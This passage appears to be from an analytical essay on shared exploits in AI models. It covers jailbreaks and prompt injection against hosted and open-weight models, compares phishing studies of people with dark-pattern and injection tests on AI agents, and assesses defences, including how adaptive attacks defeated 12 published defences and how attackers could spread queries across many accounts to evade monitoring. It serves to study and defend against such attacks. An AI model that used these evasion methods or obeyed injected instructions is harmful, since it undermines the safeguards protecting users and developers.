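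In an email to Mindgard, Moonshot said its model had generally refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests. This is compatible with Mindgard's findings, because a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still have a jailbreak that gets it to answer nearly all of them. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found such a jailbreak in another Kimi model in November. The model answered 0.3% of harmful requests when they asked directly, and up to 99.4% when they used the same short piece of text for every request. The test covered chemical, biological and cyber threats. Since Mindgard has kept its method private, outsiders can't tell whether the two exploits are related.

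Moonshot can repair the copies of Kimi K2.6 that it runs itself by adding a classifier, suspending accounts or replacing the weights, much as Anthropic and Microsoft could. Mindgard also claims that a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 could let hackers run code on the model's computing resources and connect to the internet, making it a base for cyberattacks. If those resources belong to Moonshot, it can restrict what the model may do with them.

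A developer can't control copies of its model on other people's machines. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 is openly available to developers. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or see who is still using the old one. A government order like the one Anthropic received could shut down the developer's own service, but the downloaded copies would keep working.

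For an attacker who wants dangerous answers, this makes any particular jailbreak less important. He can keep the old version indefinitely, and he may not need a jailbreak at all, because people can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. The developer can't recall the published capability or remove it with a later fix, though it may matter less over time if other tools come to offer the same help.

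Prompt injection is a different problem because the person running the copy is usually the victim and would want the repair. But a business may not hear about the flaw, or may put off changing a model that its software depends on. An attacker who knows that many businesses still run an old version can keep using an exploit long after the developer has fixed it. The owner of a downloaded copy has some options that a customer of a closed service lacks, such as retraining the weights. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey, quoted in TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada yeni skandal*, says open models could fall into the wrong hands but can also help with cyber defence.

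### Why the cases do not give a rate

In all four cases, researchers found the exploit, and nobody has publicly identified a victim. The cases are good evidence that a single flaw can put a whole product at risk, since BlackBerry Cylance, Microsoft and Anthropic each made a repair for all their customers at once. But they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most people who know about an exploit have reasons to keep quiet.

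Flaws in deployed models, and attacks that exploit them, can go unreported. A person who uses a jailbreak has got what they wanted and won't complain, and the victim of a prompt injection may never notice it. A developer whose own tests reveal a flaw can fix it without telling anyone, and one that finds signs of an attack may prefer not to publish them. If someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, others may have no record to examine.

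Publicity can also make exploits look more serious than they are. Security firms such as Mindgard and Aim sell protection against the kinds of flaw they report, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that discusses biological weapons than one that resists every attempt. Fable 5 became famous because of the government's directive, and the jailbreak alone might have attracted little attention. The surveys of the web and GitHub avoid some of this bias because they count everything that matches a definition, but they don't record what happened after an agent read the text. Estimating how often shared exploits cause harm would require both the number of attempts and their results, and for most closed models only the developers have those records.

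## Experiments on deceiving people

Deception of people is better documented than attacks on deployed models, because many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and record who clicks. A phishing email imitates a legitimate message to get someone to follow a link, open a file or reveal a password. The results can help test the claim that an attacker has to deceive people one at a time, and are relevant to Scharre's view that common sense gives people some resistance to hacking.

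The claim combines four differences between people and copies of a model. People vary, remember earlier tricks, and warn each other, and an attacker cannot rehearse on an exact duplicate of the target.

### How many people one lure catches

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an experiment on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. In each of eight months in 2023, the organisation sent every employee one simulated phishing email, using ten lures in all. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

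| Subject of the email | Recipients | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 4,931 | 1.8% |
| Login account | 12,720 | 1.9% |
| Enrolment in staff benefits | 14,691 | 7.6% |
| Shared Microsoft document | 15,683 | 9.0% |
| OneDrive document | 18,438 | 9.2% |
| Docusign document | 23,526 | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation | 17,359 | 10.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 17,676 | 18.6% |
| Dress code | 4,954 | 27.7% |
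| Vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.8% |

The least effective lure fooled about 90 of its 4,931 recipients, and the most effective fooled less than a third. An email's general theme was a poor guide to its success. The emails about benefits enrolment and vacation policy both concerned staff benefits, but one fooled four times as large a share of its recipients as the other.

Some lures fool more people than others, so people's failures are not independent, contrary to the assumption in the earlier calculation with 100,000 people. If the ten lures are typical, the correlation between two employees' failures on the same lure (ρ in the earlier formulas) is about 0.08. The number of clicks among 10,000 recipients would then vary between lures with a standard deviation of about 940, compared with 33 if the failures were independent. This is still far from the pattern of identical copies, which either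 all fail or all resist, but it is enough to make some scripts much more profitable than others.

People share some well-known weaknesses. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reviews earlier field studies, including one by Williams, Hinds and Joinson in which nine simulated phishing emails were sent to about 62,000 employees of a British public-sector organisation. Appeals to authority and urgency both increased clicks, and authority had the stronger effect.

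Some people also fall for tricks more easily than others. At UC San Diego Health, 56% of employees failed at least once over the eight months, and 3.5% failed at least four times. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given lure, about 65% would have failed at least once and only about 1% at least four times. A small group was therefore much more vulnerable than the rest, but most of the employees who failed did not fail often.

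An attacker can partly predict who is vulnerable. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. The youngest and oldest employees were more at risk, as were those with weaker computer skills. Employees who used one specialised program daily for repetitive tasks were the most vulnerable.

All these figures measure mistakes, not successful break-ins. UC San Diego Health configured its email system to let the simulations through, but a real phishing email would first have to get past the filters. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a modern computer.

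### Memory and training

Training employees after they fell for a simulated phishing email had little effect. Ho and colleagues compared employees who saw one of four kinds of training page after clicking the link with a control group that saw only an error message. The trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often on average. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course were no less likely to fail than those who had taken it long before.

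One reason may be that people hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail a later test than others assigned the same kind of training, but people who finish one may be more careful anyway. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, voluntary training even made employees more susceptible. Ho and colleagues also cite studies in which the benefits of security training disappeared after one to five months.

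Hundreds of employees at UC San Diego Health who avoided the first seven phishing emails clicked on the eighth.

These experiments mostly followed one lure with a different one, so they show that people generalise poorly from one trick to the next, much as the Go program KataGo did. They are weak evidence about whether someone who has just seen through an email would fall for it again. A person would probably resist a repeated trick better than a model in a new conversation would.

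### Warnings between colleagues

The employees were better at protecting each other than at learning from their own mistakes. Lain and colleagues added a button to the company's email program for reporting suspicious messages. Over the 15 months, employees reported thousands of emails from hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. They reported the simulated emails quickly enough to suggest that the company could detect a new campaign within minutes of its launch.

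A few alert employees can therefore protect many inattentive ones if the security team acts on their reports. This depends on employees reacting differently to the same email. If they all reacted the same way, an email that fooled one would fool everyone, and nobody would report it. A developer can build monitoring around a model but cannot count on some copies noticing an exploit that fools the others.

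Experimenters try to limit warnings between participants, which is indirect evidence that warnings work. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 12-month workplace study with more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails. The researchers divided participants into 30 groups, partly to reduce the risk that colleagues in the same department would warn each other. Click rates from such a study leave out some of the protection that warnings would give people against a real mass mailing.

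Warnings should help less if every message is different. An employee who is warned about a message announcing a fake vacation policy can look out for it, but a warning about a message that mentions one colleague's current project may not help other employees recognise the messages they receive.

### Images that mislead people as well as machines

Patterns too faint for people to see can influence human judgement, at least slightly. Image classifiers relied on such patterns in experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, and adversarial images seem to exploit that reliance.

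Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, added a layer to each of ten image classifiers to imitate the blurring of the human eye, then altered pictures to fool all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals.

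People made fewer mistakes when the researchers turned the same alterations upside down before adding them, so the alterations did more than reduce picture quality. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog. They chose the intended label more often than chance would predict. With unlimited time, however, people generally still recognised what an altered picture showed.

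In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the increase in errors over the upside-down control at 4 to 9 percentage points, apparently using data from the same 38 people. They then ran new experiments, each with nearly 400 people, in which the pictures stayed on the screen until participants answered. In one, participants saw two versions of the same picture, altered towards different objects, and had to say which looked more like one of those objects, such as which of two versions of an omelette picture looked more like a cat.

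The smallest alteration changed brightness values by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. With this alteration, 52% of people's choices matched the attack's prediction, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that the researchers had not used to design the alterations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time. Averaged over four strengths of alteration, people's bias toward the predicted version in this experiment was about 6 percentage points.

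The effect is statistically reliable, but it appears mainly when people have no good reason to prefer either answer. Participants made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them directly what a single altered picture showed. Biasing people's forced guesses is a much weaker effect than making a driver mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

Researchers disagree about how much human and machine vision have in common. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone found that people could anticipate how machines would label a wide range of adversarial images, including ones that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* argues that this agreement was weak and differed greatly between people and images. Controlling for factors such as the choice of images and the labels on offer reduced it nearly to chance. This criticism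 applies less directly to Veerabadran and colleagues, who used subtle alterations and compared two pictures that differed only in the alteration. But even in their results, alterations that made a classifier change its answer barely affected people.

### Cheaper deception and stronger persuasion

Scammers can cheaply send many people the same impersonal message, but they can study only a few victims closely. Language models weaken this trade-off. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites a study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals.

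Software can also do the research on each victim. In a field experiment described in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Czybik and colleagues used web searches and a language model to write tailored emails to around 7,700 recipients, then measured clicks. In a smaller user study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as realistic and not very suspicious. Across 35 such emails, the more personalised ones tended to be rated less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49). These ratings are weaker evidence than clicks because participants knew they were judging emails and had nothing to lose.

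Conversation gives a deceiver more chances to adapt than a single email. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, the persuader argued for a position on a British political issue, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

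The AI systems shifted opinions more than every group of people in the study, by 8.2 points compared with ordinary online workers, 5.9 with professional canvassers and 4.6 with elite debaters, who included four world champions. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

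Most of the AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. Even so, an AI that only matches a debater can talk to thousands of people at the same time, so the length of a conversation, typically 14 minutes for the political ones, no longer limits how many people one persuader can reach.

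Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone thinks or does, perhaps with true claims and for a good cause, while deception is an attempt to create a false belief. Save the Children is a real charity, and nobody in the experiment sent money to a fraudster. The results bear on deception in one respect, because some of the persuaders' claims were inaccurate and participants were poor at noticing. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

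Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's influence on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters for an election campaign but less for fraud, because the victim only has to believe the fraudster until the payment goes through.

AI persuasion also worked fairly broadly, beating human persuaders on all ten political issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups of participants. But about half of the participants who began by opposing the position they heard still did not support it after talking to an AI. The AI converted 48% of these participants, while human persuaders converted between 24% and 34%, depending on the group.

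### The same tricks on people and AI agents

Comparing failure rates from separate studies can be misleading. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contrasts human failure rates of about 9% to 20% in phishing simulations with rates above 97% for AI email agents. But the agents had system prompts optimised to make them fail, while the people faced different emails in ordinary conditions. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) avoids such a comparison because earlier studies of people used different designs and scenarios. A fair human test would also have to avoid making participants unusually suspicious.

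Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested people and AI agents on the same tasks involving dark patterns, which are deceptive website designs that lead users to buy, share or sign up for something against their wishes. For people and for six agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the table gives the share of attempts at 600 artificial tasks in which a dark pattern worked.

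| Type of dark pattern | People | Six AI agents (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking, such as adding an item to the basket | 55% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction, such as making it hard to cancel | 44% | 86–100% |
| Forced action, such as an unnecessary account | 34% | 46–72% |
| Misdirection, such as a trick question | 23% | 47–66% |
| Urgency, such as a false countdown | 23% | 50–88% |
| Social proof, such as fabricated popularity | 18% | 60–94% |
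| All types | 31% | 60–79% |

On 100 tasks from real websites, dark patterns worked on people 33% of the time and on agents 55% to 71% of the time. The agents completed nearly all of the artificial tasks when the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the difficulty of the tasks does not explain the agents' failures.

The obstruction results come closest to showing uniform failure. The agent based on GPT-4o fell for these designs in every attempt, while people fell for them in fewer than half. Most of the other figures are more ambiguous, because a rate of 70% could mean that seven in ten designs always work or that each design works 70% of the time.

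The researchers also used language models to generate the artificial designs and had an agent try each one, which may have made the designs better at fooling agents. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. More capable models would not necessarily be harder to fool, though, because in this test larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible.

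People did worse than agents in part of another comparison, *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025), which found both highly vulnerable to attacks on their privacy. Malicious instructions in a website's fine print, for instance, worked on the Claude agent 74% of the time and on the GPT-4o agent 67% of the time. But when a website made privacy protection require extra effort, people failed 67% of the time and agents almost never did. People tend to skip small chores that agents complete, so the two groups have different weaknesses.

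### What an attacker can know in advance

An attacker has to test a deception on people other than his targets. Suppose he tries the vacation-policy email on 200 workers at another hospital and 62 click. If the staff are similar, he can expect about 25% to 37% of his real targets to click. That estimate is enough to decide whether the fraud will pay, but he still doesn't know which targets will click.

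Rehearsing an exploit on a copy of a model is more informative than rehearsing a trick on people, because the exploit's success rate carries over to other copies with the same set-up and the attacker can usually retry from a fresh start. Resending the vacation-policy email to people who ignored it is less of a fresh start, because some may have recognised the trick and others may not care about vacation policy.

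People may also resist adversarial images partly because attackers have no copy of the brain they are targeting. The usual way to design such an image requires access to the classifier's weights, and nobody has the equivalent for a human brain. Elsayed and colleagues consider it possible that people with unlimited time are fundamentally more robust. They also consider it possible that such people are highly vulnerable to other images, which the method cannot find because it works on classifiers that differ from the brain. If the second explanation is right, some of the apparent difference between people and models comes from what attackers can access.

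An attacker can therefore deceive many people without much separate effort for each, contrary to the claim that people must be deceived one at a time. A single vacation-policy email went to 17,923 people, and about 5,500 of them fell for it. AI now lets an attacker adapt the script to each recipient with little extra effort. Remembering past tricks gives people limited protection against new ones, but warnings can protect a whole organisation if they arrive in time. The best-supported part of the claim is that people fail much less uniformly than copies of a model, so success with one person is weak evidence of success with the next.

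Whether this variety makes people safer depends on what the attacker needs. If he needs only one victim in an organisation, variety helps him, because even a lure that 98% of people ignore will catch someone among thousands. Copies of a robust model could be safer in this case, since an exploit that reliably fails on one would fail on all of them. If he needs to fool a particular person, the best lure at UC San Diego Health would have given him about a 31% chance, whereas an exploit he has tested on his own copy of a model may be almost certain to work. If he needs to fool nearly everyone at once, none of the lures came close, although none came from an attacker who had searched for the most effective one.

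## Experiments on limiting a shared exploit

A shared exploit does less harm if something stops it from passing from one copy to the rest, even when each copy is as easy to fool as before. A seller can give buyers copies that differ. A developer that hosts the model can repair every copy at once, or watch for attackers searching for an exploit. A business can restrict what a deceived copy can do.

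### Giving each buyer a different copy

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a seller could stop a malicious buyer from fooling other cars with an altered road sign after practising on his own car. They assumed that the buyer could show up to about a million images to his own copy of the model, but only one or a few to the victim's copy. They also assumed that he might know the seller's method for making the copies differ, but not the secret random number used for each copy.

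One way to make copies differ is to train each one separately on the same data with different random choices. The researchers trained ten classifiers this way to recognise 43 types of German traffic sign. They then used HopSkipJump, a standard search method, to find adversarial inputs for one classifier, and these fooled another 7.0% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 6.5%). Identical copies would all have been fooled. But each copy took about an hour to train, so training 100,000 copies would take 12 years on a single graphics processor.

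Their alternative, parameter rewriting, takes less computation. It starts from one trained classifier and adds a small component to each copy. The component uses hidden patterns generated from that copy's secret number to score each image for the 43 signs, and the copy adds these scores to the classifier's. This barely affects results on ordinary images because the classifier usually scores the right sign far above the others. Accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.3%.

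An attacker's search makes small changes to an image and keeps those that move it closer to getting a wrong answer. The added scores mislead this search by creating steep false slopes, so it usually ends at an image that exploits the added component instead of the classifier. The same image rarely works on another copy, which has its false slopes in different places. The component takes up two kilobytes per copy.

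The table shows how often an adversarial input found on one copy also fooled another. The last column covers a second dataset, of animals and vehicles.

| How the copies differ | Signs, HopSkipJump | Signs, boundary attack | Signs, GeoDA attack | Animals and vehicles, all three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | 7.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% | 5.5–27.0% |
| Added component | 0.5% | 0.7% | 8.4% | 2.5–9.2% |
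| Both | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.5–5.3% |
| Shuffled scores, with no extra component | 19.8% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 20.5–34.0% |

At a replication rate of 0.5%, a sign designed on one car would fool about 500 of 100,000 others on average. But that rate is the added component's best result, and against GeoDA the component did no better than separate training. Using both methods was the most reliable.

The component did little to protect the copy the attacker searched on, and HopSkipJump still fooled that copy 96.4% of the time. All the copies also still share the original classifier's flaws, and an input that exploits one of these flaws should work on every copy. An attacker who knows this can try to avoid the false slopes, for example by buying several copies under different names. Zhang and colleagues simulated this attack by averaging the outputs of the attacker's copies, which partly cancelled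 out the false slopes. They kept only the inputs that fooled all of those copies. The attacker's success rate against a new copy rose steadily with the number of copies he owned.

*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) found that attacks tended to exploit either the added component or the original classifier, and rarely both equally. Because the original classifier was most vulnerable on images it classified with low confidence, the researchers gave the component more influence on those images. They also gave it more influence on images where the classifier was confident enough to tolerate more interference. With this change, the pooled attack's success rate levelled off at about 15%, however many copies the attacker combined.

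The results in both papers may understate what a determined attacker could do. The search methods look for the smallest alteration that works, so the resulting images are only barely misclassified. An attacker willing to alter a sign more visibly could probably fool more copies.

These small classifiers also differ greatly from language models. Training a separate large model for each customer would be far too expensive, and Zhang and colleagues leave text to future work. They suggest that the shuffling method would be the easiest to adapt, but it did worse than separate training in five of the six tests. It also relies on the right answer scoring far above the rest, while a language model often has several plausible next words. Many jailbreaks are also ordinary text that a person wrote without using gradients. Some of the poems that jailbroke models from several developers would presumably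 still work after a small change to one model's weights.

### Varying the prompt instead of the weights

Changing the text around a user's message takes far fewer resources than changing a language model. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) tests a defence that puts randomly chosen markers between the developer's instructions and outside text, so that an attacker can't imitate the boundary. It reports that the defence stopped over 98% of injections and added 0.06 milliseconds per request.

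Polymorphic Prompt Assembling chose its markers from a fixed pool, so an attacker who learned one could use it in later requests. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) instead generated new markers for every request. One type of injection had made the model reveal its markers 46.7% of the time, but with the new method a leaked marker was useless for the next request. The success rate of another injection fell from 88% to 38%. An attacker who could try that injection five times would still have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

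*AlcaTRAz* (2026) tests a defence that rewrites the user's whole prompt according to a rule the attacker doesn't know. Its experiments used only fixed attacks written without any defence in mind, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about the rewriting.

Varying each request does less to stop an attacker from reusing an exploit than varying each customer's copy. An attacker who practises on his own account faces the same random variation as his victims, so his success rate should carry over to them. If each customer had a fixed secret instead, he would learn less from practising on his own account, although he could then learn about a particular victim's secret through repeated attempts.

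### Repairing every copy at once

Shared weights can also help the defender. If a developer hosts all the copies, one change to the weights or to the classifiers around them protects every user without anyone having to install anything. A hospital that finds a weakness in its staff has to train each person separately, and the training at UC San Diego Health hardly helped. A central fix doesn't reach downloaded copies of open-weight models, whose owners decide whether to update.

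Attackers can reword an exploit, so a repair that blocked only the exact original would achieve little. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. They used six jailbreak strategies against three language models, each with a classifier that screened inputs. For each strategy, another language model made 1,000 attempts to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the researchers trained the classifier on the results.

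On average, this cut the success rate by 99.6% for new jailbreaks using the same strategies and by 93.6% for variants the classifier hadn't seen. Without the generated examples, the average success rate across both groups was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all of them. Simple text-matching rules also worked well on familiar jailbreaks after one example, but did noticeably worse on variants.

False refusals rose very little, partly because Peng and colleagues adjusted the classifier to keep its original refusal rate. But they trained and tested it on harmless messages from the same collection, so a developer might see more false refusals from its own users. The variants were also chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker could probe the repaired classifier and design the next jailbreak around it.

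*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in commercial use, which updates a safeguard classifier sold by Sangfor, a technology company in Shenzhen. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor found 15 new threats that the classifier needed to handle, and the system dealt with 14 of them without engineers taking over.

A typical repair took about 16 hours: two for people to confirm and describe the threat, five to generate some 4,000 training examples, three to check them and six to retrain the classifier. Two of the six repairs the researchers studied in detail needed another eight hours. The same work had taken 40 to 90 hours by hand.

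The repairs reduced both missed attacks and false refusals. The original classifier caught 97% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but also blocked 67% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 98% and blocked 1.7%. For requests to facilitate gambling, it caught 43% before the repair and 99% after, while the share of harmless messages it blocked fell from 18% to 1.5%. The training examples included harmless messages in the same style or on the same subject, so blocking everything that looked similar would have produced errors in training.

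It also improved on three sets of published attacks that the researchers had kept out of its training. Its scores rose from 71–82 to 92–97 on a 100-point measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false refusals. Scores on six general safety tests changed little or improved slightly.

These are strong results for routine threats, but several of the researchers work for the vendor, and the 16 hours exclude the time before anyone notices an attack. Sangfor also needs at least 30 examples before it starts a repair. The system couldn't handle one threat, an attack in a language with little available text, which the models generating the training examples knew poorly. It covers only single requests or exchanges, not jailbreaks spread over a long conversation.

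Other self-updating filters have different weaknesses. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) looks for messages unlike those it has seen and then retrains. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two update steps, compared with four for the LlamaGuard filter. But when Ming and colleagues tested it on two kinds of harmful misinformation that read like ordinary text, it flagged nothing as unusual and never retrained. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its defences by searching for newly published jailbreaks and research papers, which should help against public exploits but not against those that attackers keep secret.

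When a model is hosted centrally, a bad repair spreads as quickly as a good one. If a new filter wrongly blocks 1.5% of harmless messages on some subject, it does so across all customers. Testing an update before release reduces this risk but leaves the exploit open for longer.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that quick repair may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs many exchanges, or when people tend to try a new jailbreak on minor requests first, because the developer has time to respond.

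### Watching traffic as a whole

A developer might detect an attacker before they find a working exploit. AISI's automated attack sent about 660,000 queries to develop a jailbreak against Anthropic's classifiers and about 800,000 against OpenAI's. When a system judges each message separately, the attack uses both blocked and allowed queries to improve. A system that compares messages could detect hundreds of thousands of related attempts, many of them blocked.

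AISI therefore recommends monitoring batches of traffic. It warns that better classifiers alone may not be enough, because its attack is a general method for finding new jailbreaks rather than one flaw that a developer could patch. AISI's own accounts were exempt from bans, but it says repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

An attacker can respond by spreading the queries over more accounts. With 1,000 accounts and 30 days, 660,000 queries come to only 22 per account per day, which could look like normal use. The developer would have to connect the accounts through the content or timing of their messages, which requires keeping the messages for a while.

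In its statement on the Claude Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks probably isn't possible for any developer at present. It aims instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to detect and shut down those that succeed. Anthropic has required 30-day retention of customer data since it launched Fable 5. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that sophisticated misuse can consist of many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not enough.

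Many customers objected, especially in regulated industries such as banking and healthcare. Storing data with another company can require them to change contracts and notify their own customers, and rules may limit who can read the data. Anthropic plans to let businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage. Its automated systems will analyse a moving window of traffic there and send any warnings to the customer, without requiring Anthropic's staff to review the traffic. Until this system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retention, which leaves a gap in the monitoring.

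The new arrangement should suit a company trying to detect stolen passwords or a malicious employee. It may be less suited to detecting a search spread across several companies, depending on whether the automated systems can compare records that each company stores separately. A customer running the search itself would also receive the warnings about it.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic gives a detection rate, so the case for this kind of monitoring is still based mostly on reasoning rather than measured results. Sangfor's classifier is a modest practical example. The system measures how much each conversation differs from the classifier's training data, groups the most unusual ones by similarity, and alerts staff once a group has 30 members. The staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm or just a new topic. Ming and colleagues use this only to find new harmful subjects. They rely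 on people to collect jailbreak techniques, which they consider too varied to detect reliably by automatic means.

Monitoring is most promising against attacks that need a very large number of queries. A skilled person may need only a few hundred attempts, and someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum needs no trial and error.

### Defences against people who know them

Many papers proposing defences report that almost no attacks succeed, but they often test with old attacks that were not designed to beat the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The team, which included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants.

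| Type of defence | Defences | Result of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating the trusted instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% succeeded |
| Adding an optimised protective instruction | RPO | 96–98% succeeded |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, Meta SecAlign, StruQ | 96–100% succeeded |
| Filtering with a separate classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% succeeded |
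| Filtering with a separate classifier | PIGuard | 71% succeeded |
| Checking with a hidden prompt | MELON | 76% succeeded, rising to 95% when the attacker knew the design |
| Checking with a hidden prompt | Data Sentinel | Attackers got past it in every case |

The same defences had looked excellent against older attacks in standard tests, with attack success rates as low as 1% for the marking and repeating methods and 2% for Meta SecAlign. In a smaller comparison, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

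MELON defends against prompt injection by running the model a second time with a hidden prompt and looking for actions that the user's request can't explain. Keeping the design secret lowered attackers' success rate by only about 19 percentage points, because many injections got past the check by chance. If every customer's copy uses the same hidden prompt, an attacker also needs to discover it only once.

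Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including large computing budgets and, for the filters, the confidence score behind each decision. They wanted to find out whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take, so their percentages don't contradict the evidence that some safeguards now take experts many hours to defeat. They also found filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, although the filters couldn't catch many of the successful injections without blocking far more harmless text.

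They found that models trained on known attacks still failed against nearly every adapted one. This raises doubts about rapid repair, because the good results on unseen variants in Peng and colleagues' experiment may not last once attackers respond. A developer could keep repairing the model, but each repair might stop only the latest kind of attack.

### Restricting what a deceived copy can do

Spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign all try to make the model itself distinguish its user's instructions from text written by strangers. An injection succeeds when the model mistakes a stranger's text for its user's instructions. Ordinary software around the model can enforce limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, it can let an assistant read email but send messages only to people inside the company, or fix the assistant's list of permitted actions before it reads anything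 from outside. A deceived copy would still try to leak a document to a stranger, but the software would block the message.

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated worked in this way. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested something similar. An automated attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model under nine arrangements of defences, revising its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

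Other models were no safer without the check. With their default safety settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the researchers had planted, the first two within ten rounds. The check doesn't depend on a model's weights, so it could protect any of them and would keep working if the developer replaced the model with a new version.

Keeping planted secrets out of an answer is unusually easy for a program, because its developer can specify in advance what to look for. Removing hidden comments, which stopped the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's GitHub test, is also unusually easy. Writing a rule that recognises misleading advice, or a confidential fact that the model has paraphrased, is much harder.

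Strict limits also make an assistant less useful. One that can email only colleagues can't answer customers, and one that never acts on outside text can't follow the instructions in a supplier's invoice, even when the user wants it to. A business could ask an employee to approve each risky action, but people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop checking them. An attacker can also stay within the limits, for instance by tricking an assistant that is allowed to pay invoices into paying a false one.

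Restricted permissions therefore help most against prompt injection in agents with narrow, predictable jobs. They offer little protection against a jailbreak when the user wants only information, because the answer itself is the harmful result.

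## How much robustness a shared exploit demands

A developer can repair every copy of a model, make the copies differ or restrict what each one may do. None of these measures rules out every exploit, so the developer still has to decide how much protection is enough. If the attacker wants money, a short calculation gives part of the answer.

### When a search pays

Let C be the cost of finding an exploit, N the number of copies the attacker reaches before the developer repairs them, p the chance that the exploit works on a copy, g the gain from each success and c the cost of each use. One use brings in pg on average and costs c, so the attack makes a profit when

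N(pg − c) > C.

Suppose an exploit works half the time (p = 0.5), each success earns the attacker $20, and each use costs him $1. He makes $9 per copy on average. If he can reach 100,000 copies, searching for the exploit is worthwhile as long as the search costs less than $900,000. If the developer repairs the copies after the attacker has reached 1,000, the limit falls to $9,000. If only one search in ten finds an exploit, each search has to cost less than a tenth of these amounts.

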